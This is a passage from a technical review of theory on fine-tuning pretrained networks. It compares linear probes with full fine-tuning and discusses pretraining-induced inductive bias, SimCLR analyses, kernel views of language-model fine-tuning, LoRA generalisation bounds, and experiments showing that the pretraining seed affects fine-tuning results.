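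Training the output layer much faster than the encoder also preserved the old features in this experiment, as did penalising the encoder for moving away from its pretrained weights. Every method except the probe fitted the training data almost perfectly, so Boursier and Flammarion attribute the differences in test error to implicit bias. However, Kumar and colleagues found on Living-17 that probing before fine-tuning worked better than either a penalty or a higher learning rate for the output layer. The best method may depend on how much the encoder still has to learn.

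One larger experiment goes against the claim that probes do better when the source changes. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer on one DomainNet domain at a time and tested it on the others. Averaged over the training domains, the probe scored lowest of seven methods, at 61%, and full fine-tuning scored highest, at 73%. These are the best scores reached at any point in training, but Kumar and colleagues also stopped fine-tuning at its best point and still found that the probe did better.

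The two teams used different encoders, training domains and versions of DomainNet. Li and colleagues' encoder was trained on ImageNet labels, and its features may have suited sketches and diagrams less well. That would fit the theory, which predicts an advantage for probes only when the features are good. But the theory defines good features by their distance from ideal features, which nobody can observe in a real network, so it is hard to predict which method will win before running the experiment.

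### Can a theory of probes stand in for one of fine-tuning?

A guarantee for probes extends to fine-tuning in one limited way. An engineer can train a probe and a fine-tuned network, compare them on held-out labelled examples and keep the better one. With 10,000 held-out examples, we can be 95% confident that the chosen classifier's error on new examples from the same source is at most about 3 percentage points above the probe's. This protects the engineer if fine-tuning goes badly, but it doesn't explain why fine-tuning often does much better than the probe.

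A theory of probes would be more useful if good probe results reliably predicted good fine-tuned results. Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, tested this with 26 encoders that other teams had pretrained on ImageNet. They ranked the encoders by several kinds of accuracy on ImageNet and eleven other datasets, then compared the rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

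Probe accuracy on ImageNet was the best general predictor of results on the other datasets, with an average correlation of 0.85. This average includes correlations with the accuracy of other probes, which is easier to predict. On datasets with new categories, ImageNet probe accuracy had a correlation of about 0.95 with the accuracy of a classifier that compared each image with its nearest neighbours in the frozen representation.

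Fine-tuned results were harder to predict. The ranking after full fine-tuning on ImageNet correlated at only 0.73 with the ranking after fine-tuning on datasets with new categories, and at 0.61 with the ranking on datasets with new visual styles. Probes on ImageNet predicted these fine-tuned rankings better, and fine-tuning on 10% of the ImageNet labels predicted them best. Marks and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the other datasets are small, so fine-tuning on them takes about as many steps as fine-tuning on a fraction of ImageNet.

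Probe accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide to which encoder to fine-tune, although Marks and colleagues cite work by Newell and Deng that found no correlation between probe and fine-tuned performance. Ranking encoders by probe accuracy also doesn't show how much their fine-tuned performance will differ. For example, the unrelated pretraining images that Shi and colleagues added hurt the probe far more than the fine-tuned network.

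Probes are least informative when the encoder lacks a feature that fine-tuning could learn. In Boursier and Flammarion's experiment, the best fine-tuning methods learned the missing feature and reached an error well below the lowest the probe could achieve. The probe's error shows that something is missing, but not how many labelled examples the network would need to learn it.

The architecture also affects how much fine-tuning adds. Encoders trained by reconstruction gain more from fine-tuning than contrastive ones, and Marks and colleagues found that most of this difference was associated with the architecture. Researchers had attributed it to reconstruction producing useful features that are hard for a linear probe to read. Vision transformers had higher fine-tuned accuracy than their probe accuracy would suggest, and DINO and MoCo v3 both showed this pattern when a transformer replaced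 a ResNet-50. Neither method uses reconstruction, so the comparison doesn't rule out an additional effect of the pretraining task. But if the architecture matters this much, a probe guarantee that leaves it out can't be used to predict how much fine-tuning will improve the result.

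## What do existing theories of fine-tuning explain?

In simplified settings, existing theories explain how pretraining steers a network towards features it already has, how SimCLR can reduce the number of labels a network needs, and why some language models hardly change during fine-tuning. Some also give numerical guarantees for real models, but only after fine-tuning, and mainly when the update is very small. None can predict from the pretraining loss alone how well a model will fine-tune, and a recent experiment suggests that no theory could.

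### How pretraining changes what fine-tuning prefers

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, study diagonal linear networks, in which each input coordinate has its own path to the output. The path multiplies the coordinate by a first-layer weight w and then by an output weight v, so the coordinate's total weight is the product wv. (Each path has a second copy that the network subtracts, which lets the output start at zero.)

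Training has three stages:

1. The network learns a pretraining task from labelled examples. Call the total weight it gives to coordinate d at the end b_d.
2. The first-layer weights stay, and the output weights return to a small fixed value, here zero.
3. Both layers train on the new task until the network fits every label exactly.

When there are fewer labelled examples than coordinates, many sets of total weights z_d fit the new labels. Anguita and colleagues prove that fine-tuning finds the set with the smallest total penalty, where the penalty on one coordinate is

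$$q(z_d) = \frac{a_d}{2}\left[1 - \sqrt{1 + \frac{z_d^2}{a_d^2}} + \frac{z_d}{a_d}\,\mathrm{arcsinh}\frac{z_d}{a_d}\right], \qquad a_d = c\,(1+\lambda)\left(1 + \sqrt{1 + \frac{b_d^2}{c^2}}\right)$$

Here w and v are the first-layer and output-layer weights before pretraining, c = w² + v² is their combined size, and λ = (w² − v²)/c is their balance. The balance is near 1 if the first layer has nearly all the weight and near −1 if the output layer does.

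Pretraining affects the penalty only through a_d, which is larger for coordinates that the pretraining task used. When z_d is much smaller than a_d, the penalty is about z_d²/(4a_d), so a larger a_d means a smaller penalty for the same weight. With c = 0.001 and λ = 0, a_d is about 1 for a coordinate with a pretrained weight of 1, and 0.002 for one that pretraining did not use. The penalty on a tiny weight is therefore 500 times larger for the unused coordinate. The used coordinate has the smaller penalty because pretraining enlarged its first-layer weight, so a small change in its output weight has a large effect.

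When z_d is much larger than a_d, the penalty is roughly proportional to the size of z_d, which favours solutions that use few coordinates. This is the rich regime in this model. Squared penalties correspond to the lazy regime.

### Two coordinates, one of them pretrained

Suppose pretraining gave the first coordinate a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0. Fine-tuning then uses a single labelled example, the input (1, 2) with the label 1. The label could equal the first coordinate (weights 1 and 0) or half the second (weights 0 and 0.5). Both rules fit the example, so the penalty determines the solution. The table shows the solution for four choices of starting weights.

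| Size c | Balance λ | Weight on pretrained coordinate | Weight on new coordinate | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.004 | lazy, depends on pretraining |
| 0.001 | −0.999 | 0.30 | 0.35 | rich, depends on pretraining |
| 0.001 | −0.999999 | 0.01 | 0.49 | rich, nearly independent of pretraining |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | lazy, independent of pretraining |

The network in the top row reuses the pretrained coordinate almost exclusively. If pretraining had ignored both coordinates, the same starting weights would have led to 0.03 and 0.48, so pretraining reverses which coordinate the network relies on more. This helps if the label is the first coordinate but hurts if it is half the second coordinate.

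The balance λ doesn't affect which function this network learns in pretraining. Two networks can therefore compute the same function after pretraining and still generalise differently after fine-tuning, because they divide that function differently between their layers.

Anguita and colleagues also prove that a network can't have both the strongest possible reuse and the strongest possible preference for few coordinates. The lazy regime that depends on pretraining worked best when both tasks used exactly the same coordinates, and the rich regime that is nearly independent of pretraining worked best when they shared none. When the new task used only a few of the pretrained coordinates, it helped to combine some reuse with some preference for few coordinates. They compared the regimes by calculating their errors with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that isn't fully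 rigorous, and simulations agreed with the results.

The theory was tested on a ResNet-18 pretrained on 98 classes of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on the other two, with 50 random choices of classes. Starting the early layers with smaller weights improved accuracy after fine-tuning, as the theory predicts, although the different scales did not always rank in a consistent order. Making all the starting weights larger reduced accuracy. Shrinking the output layer before fine-tuning helped for intermediate numbers of examples. The changes to the representation also fitted the regime that combines reuse with a preference for few features, because fine-tuning reduced the number of dimensions in the last layer and most of those that remained were already there after pretraining. In small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, smaller starting weights in the first layer generally helped too.

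These experiments support the predicted directions of the effects, but they don't test the error formula, because nobody knows which "coordinates" two image tasks share. They also used only supervised pretraining. To extend the theory to SimCLR, we would need to know how large the contrastive loss makes the encoder's weight on each feature. Xue and colleagues calculated such weights for a simple linear encoder, so we might be able to combine the two analyses.

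### SimCLR followed by fine-tuning

One analysis, Zhang and Cao's (2024) *Understanding the Benefits of SimCLR Pre-Training in Two-Layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, covers contrastive pretraining, fine-tuning and overparameterised networks together. It uses artificial images made of two patches, which can appear in either order. One patch is a fixed signal, multiplied by +1 or −1 according to the class. The other is random noise that contains no information about the class. Let R be the length of the signal divided by the typical length of the noise, so a small R means a hard task.

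The encoder is a set of filters, each of which applies the same weights to both patches. In pretraining the encoder is linear, and a fixed projection head adds the outputs for the two patches. After pretraining, the head is removed, and each filter gets a nonlinear activation that raises positive values to a power p above 2. Output weights then assign a random half of the filters to one class and the remaining half to the other. Fine-tuning changes all the filters but not these output weights.

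Zhang and Cao compare their result with an earlier theorem by Yuan Cao and co-workers on training the same network from random weights. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the requirements are:

| Training | Unlabelled images | Labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| From random weights | none | 1/R^p |
| SimCLR, then fine-tuning | 1/R² | a number that does not depend on R |

For R = 0.1 and p = 3, training from random weights needs about 1,000 labels. With SimCLR, about 100 unlabelled images can take their place, along with a small number of labelled ones. In both cases the network can fit its training labels almost perfectly. But with too few labels, a network trained from random weights does so by using the noise, and its test loss stays above a fixed level. The pretrained network's test loss becomes very small, so pretraining can turn harmful overfitting into benign overfitting. (The training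 labels here are all correct, unlike those in the earlier theorems on benign overfitting.)

The proof shows that early SimCLR training acts like the power method, a standard way of finding a matrix's leading eigenvector, because each step multiplies the filters by nearly the same matrix. The signal is the same in every image while the noise varies, so with enough unlabelled images the leading eigenvector points almost exactly along the signal. The filters therefore grow fastest in that direction. When fine-tuning begins, some filters already respond much more to the signal than to the noise in the labelled images, and the activation function increases this difference.

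This mechanism leaves out a lot of SimCLR. The proof keeps the outputs so small that every wrong candidate has almost the same weight in the loss, and the temperature only changes the speed of learning. In real SimCLR, the hardest candidates dominate the loss at the temperature that works best. The proof also assumes, as Arora and colleagues did, that the two views are independent images from the same class, which isn't true of real crops. The labelled images come from the same source as the unlabelled ones, so the theorem doesn't cover transfer. The analysis also doesn't explain why discarding a trained head helps, because its head is a fixed sum.

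The theorem also requires enormous inputs. For R = 0.1, p = 3, 100 unlabelled images and 10 labelled ones, it needs about 10¹⁴ coordinates per patch, ignoring constants. Zhang and Cao's own simulation suggests that the effect doesn't depend on inputs this large. With 250 unlabelled images, one term in the condition, the fourth power of that number, is already about 3.9 billion. The simulation's patches had only 400 coordinates, and pretraining followed by training on 40 labelled images still gave a much lower test loss.

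### When language models hardly need to change

A language model with over 100 million parameters can learn a new task from a few dozen labelled examples without overfitting badly. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) ask whether this is because fine-tuning is lazy, in which case the standard theory of linear models applies. The NTK here is computed from the pretrained model, so its measure of similarity can reflect what that model has already learned.

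Their main theorem covers fine-tuning with a prompt. To classify a film review, for example, one can add "It was" and compare the model's probabilities for "great" and "terrible" as the next word. This makes the task resemble the missing-word problems from pretraining. The theorem assumes that wider models start closer to the right answers, with no error left in the limit of infinite width. Under this assumption and some technical conditions, fine-tuning becomes lazy as the width grows.

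Malladi and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa on 14 language tasks. The table shows the test accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning and of a classifier based on the kernel at the pretrained weights, both with 64 labelled examples per class.

| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Topic of news articles (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
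| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

The kernel reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned accuracy on 12 of the 14 tasks, and fine-tuning consistently looked lazy on 8. However, the test for laziness was generous, since a linear approximation passed if it achieved half the improvement that fine-tuning did. Removing the prompt could widen the gap between fine-tuning and the kernel from 3 points to 16.

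The theorem's explanation fits some tasks better than others. RoBERTa was already good at judging film reviews before fine-tuning, as the theorem assumes. But the kernel also did well on some tasks where RoBERTa started close to chance, and did badly on SNLI, where RoBERTa started well above chance. Malladi and colleagues suspect that awkward prompts are part of the problem. Their theory describes how the model changes during fine-tuning but doesn't predict its error on new examples, which they measure by experiment.

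### Guarantees for small updates

Many engineers fine-tune large models by training far fewer parameters than the model contains. LoRA, the best-known method, keeps each weight matrix W fixed and adds the product BA of two much smaller matrices, where B has r columns and A has r rows. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million.

Malladi and colleagues use the kernel to explain why this can work. At the start of training, LoRA replaces the network's gradients with random projections of them, and random projections to enough dimensions nearly preserve the similarity between vectors. LoRA therefore has almost the same kernel as full fine-tuning, and finds almost the same solution if training is lazy. A similar argument applies to fine-tuning in a random low-dimensional subspace of all the weights. A task's intrinsic dimension is the smallest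 number of dimensions that works nearly as well as full fine-tuning. Armen Aghajanyan and co-workers found that it is low for pretrained language models.

A low intrinsic dimension also makes it easier to guarantee performance on new examples. If the labelled data played no part in pretraining, only the bits in the update count towards the description-length bound that Wilson uses. Suppose fine-tuning changes 1,000 numbers, stored with 8 bits each, and the resulting model makes no errors on 50,000 labelled examples. The test error is then at most about 24%, with 95% confidence, however large the pretrained model is. An update this short also can't memorise many wrong labels, so part of the argument by Bansal and colleagues still holds even though the encoder changes.

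But this does not explain why fine-tuning succeeds with a few dozen examples. With 32 examples, the same bound is about 96% even for an update of ten 8-bit numbers.

Several papers give guarantees of this kind. *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) proves that, for a version of LoRA with random factors, the generalisation gap grows no faster than √(r/N) for rank r and N examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that this rate can't be improved in general. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates bounds for language models trained on problems with automatically checked answers, with updates as small as a single number. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds the error of models fine-tuned to check whether other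 models' outputs are safe. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports non-vacuous bounds for LoRA on Llama-2, but only per token. The tokens in a text depend on one another, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of separate examples would.

These theories come closest to giving useful guarantees for real fine-tuned models, but they use the pretrained model only as a fixed starting point. The guarantee is good if a small update fits the labels, but the theory doesn't explain why pretraining made such an update possible. Bounds based on distance from the pretrained weights, such as the one by Gouk and colleagues, don't explain this either.

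### From pretraining loss to downstream error

Deng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *On the Generalization Ability of Unsupervised Pretraining*, try to fill this gap by including pretraining in the bound. Let E be the encoder's excess pretraining loss, meaning how far it is above the lowest possible loss. Their bound on the excess downstream error has the form

$$A\,E^{\beta} + \text{complexity of the new head} + 4M\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} + D\right) + \text{task mismatch}$$

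where M is the largest value the downstream loss can take, n is the number of labelled examples and δ is the chance that the bound fails. D measures the difference between the pretraining inputs and the downstream inputs. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never coincide. The task mismatch is the error that remains with the encoder that is best for pretraining.

The second stage in Deng and colleagues' theorem trains only a new head on a frozen encoder, although they call it fine-tuning. The theorem's main advantage is that a more complicated encoder requires more unlabelled data, which are usually plentiful, rather than more labelled data. They prove that β is ½ for masked autoencoders followed by a two-class task, assuming that some encoder and decoder can reconstruct the missing patches perfectly.

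The term D makes the bound vacuous in that case. The pretraining images have missing patches and the downstream images are whole, so the two rarely coincide and D is close to 1. The bound is then about 4M or more, but the loss cannot exceed M.

The constants A and β come from a stronger assumption, which Deng and colleagues call transferability. It requires that the trained encoder does worse downstream than the best encoder for pretraining by at most A·E^β. If the two have the same pretraining loss, E is zero and the trained encoder can't do worse. But Saunshi and colleagues showed that encoders with the same contrastive loss can range from perfect to nearly useless downstream. A theorem of this kind therefore needs a proof that its pretraining task rules out such cases.

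Their experiment also shows why the generalisation gap alone is a poor way to compare fine-tuning with a probe. They pretrained a masked autoencoder on CIFAR-10 and used 4,096 labelled photographs from STL-10.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 65.7% | 55.3% | 10.4 points |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 100% | 70.8% | 29.2 points |

Fine-tuning has nearly three times the probe's gap but is much more accurate on new images. Penalising the head's complexity during pretraining, as the theory suggests, raised test accuracy to 56.8% for the probe and 71.5% for fine-tuning.

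### Same pretraining loss, different results

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) tested how well pretraining loss predicts the results of fine-tuning. Yang and Park built an artificial world of 5,175 cities, each with a position on a map. They trained small transformers on lines of text giving distances, angles and other geometric relations between cities. The text never gave the cities' positions, so the models had to infer them from these relations. The 278 models differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the data.

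They then fine-tuned every model on a new task, finding the signed angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In each training example, either all four cities were in the Americas or none were. The test examples combined cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle.

The final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Always giving the most common angle would score 0.10. Most models learned the training task well, with a median accuracy of 0.89 on new examples that did not mix regions. Only 15 of the 278 models scored 0.30 or more on mixed examples, and 2 of those were among the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss. The pretraining seed mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed, accounting for about 74% of the variation in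 a random sample of 43 models, each fine-tuned ten times.

To find the cause, Yang and Park intervened on the representation. When they supplied a map of the cities' true positions during both stages of training, accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.90, but shuffled positions gave no improvement. They also tried to transfer the ability from a good model to two poor ones. One method trained the poor model to match the good model's internal representation of ordinary pretraining text, and the other trained it to match the good model's next-character predictions.

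| What the poor model copied | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Predictions | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Predictions, with five times the weight | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Representation, before fine-tuning only | 0.20, falling to 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Representation, before and during fine-tuning | 0.28 | 0.27 |

The poor model benefited from copying the good model's representation but not its predictions. The benefit was small or temporary unless the poor model kept matching the good one during fine-tuning. The transferred representation therefore provides a better starting point and also restrains the changes that fine-tuning makes.

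### What this means for guarantees

Yang and Park also ran a test in which they stopped pretraining when each model reached almost exactly the same loss. Accuracy on mixed examples after fine-tuning still ranged from 7.8% to 45.3%. A guarantee that uses only the pretraining loss must hold for the worst of these models, so it can't guarantee an error on mixed examples below about 92%, even for the best model, whose error was about 55%.

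Saunshi and colleagues identified the same problem for contrastive learning, but some of their examples were encoders that training might never find. Yang and Park's models all came from ordinary training with the same architecture, data and algorithm, so adding the architecture and algorithm to a guarantee would not distinguish the good models from the poor ones. A theorem would have to use some measurement of the representation itself, or describe how often training finds a good one.

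Anguita and colleagues' model allows for part of this, because networks that compute the same function can fine-tune differently. But in their model the possible features are fixed in advance, and with enough data, pretraining always finds the right ones, so the seed doesn't affect which features it finds. The kernel view also allows models with similar predictions to have different gradients, but its theorem about prompts doesn't apply because every model in this experiment started at chance on the new task.

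The distance-based view gets some support. Models whose weights moved less in fine-tuning tended to do better on mixed examples, with a correlation of −0.40. But this distance accounts for only about 16% of the variation, and it is measured after fine-tuning. The best predictor before fine-tuning was how well a linear probe could read the answer from the model's representation, yet the 27 models with the highest probe scores included only 7 of the 15 good ones. Yang and Park found no property of the representation that reliably predicts the result.

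The experiment used a small synthetic world, so it can't show how common such differences are in practice. The models had six layers and a hidden size of 128, and the test required them to combine two regions that the fine-tuning examples kept apart. Most models did well on examples like those used in fine-tuning, so the experiment is not strong evidence against a guarantee that covers only data from the same source as the fine-tuning examples.

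Yang and Park found similar effects in Pythia, using ten pretraining seeds at each of two model sizes. The models learned facts such as which city a person lives in and which country the city is in, and then had to name the person's country. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy across seeds ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for the 160-million-parameter models and from 0.30 to 0.54 for the 410-million-parameter models. Copying a deep layer from a strong 160-million-parameter model raised a weak one's accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40, while holding the weak model close to its own original representation raised it only to 0.26. Copying early layers gave no extra benefit.

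These models are still small by current standards, and the facts were invented. They were also pretrained on text with a next-token loss. Images and contrastive losses may behave differently, because cropping and colour distortion restrict what an encoder can learn in ways that next-token prediction does not. To test this, researchers could pretrain many SimCLR encoders with different seeds, match their losses, and compare them after fine-tuning on images from a new source.
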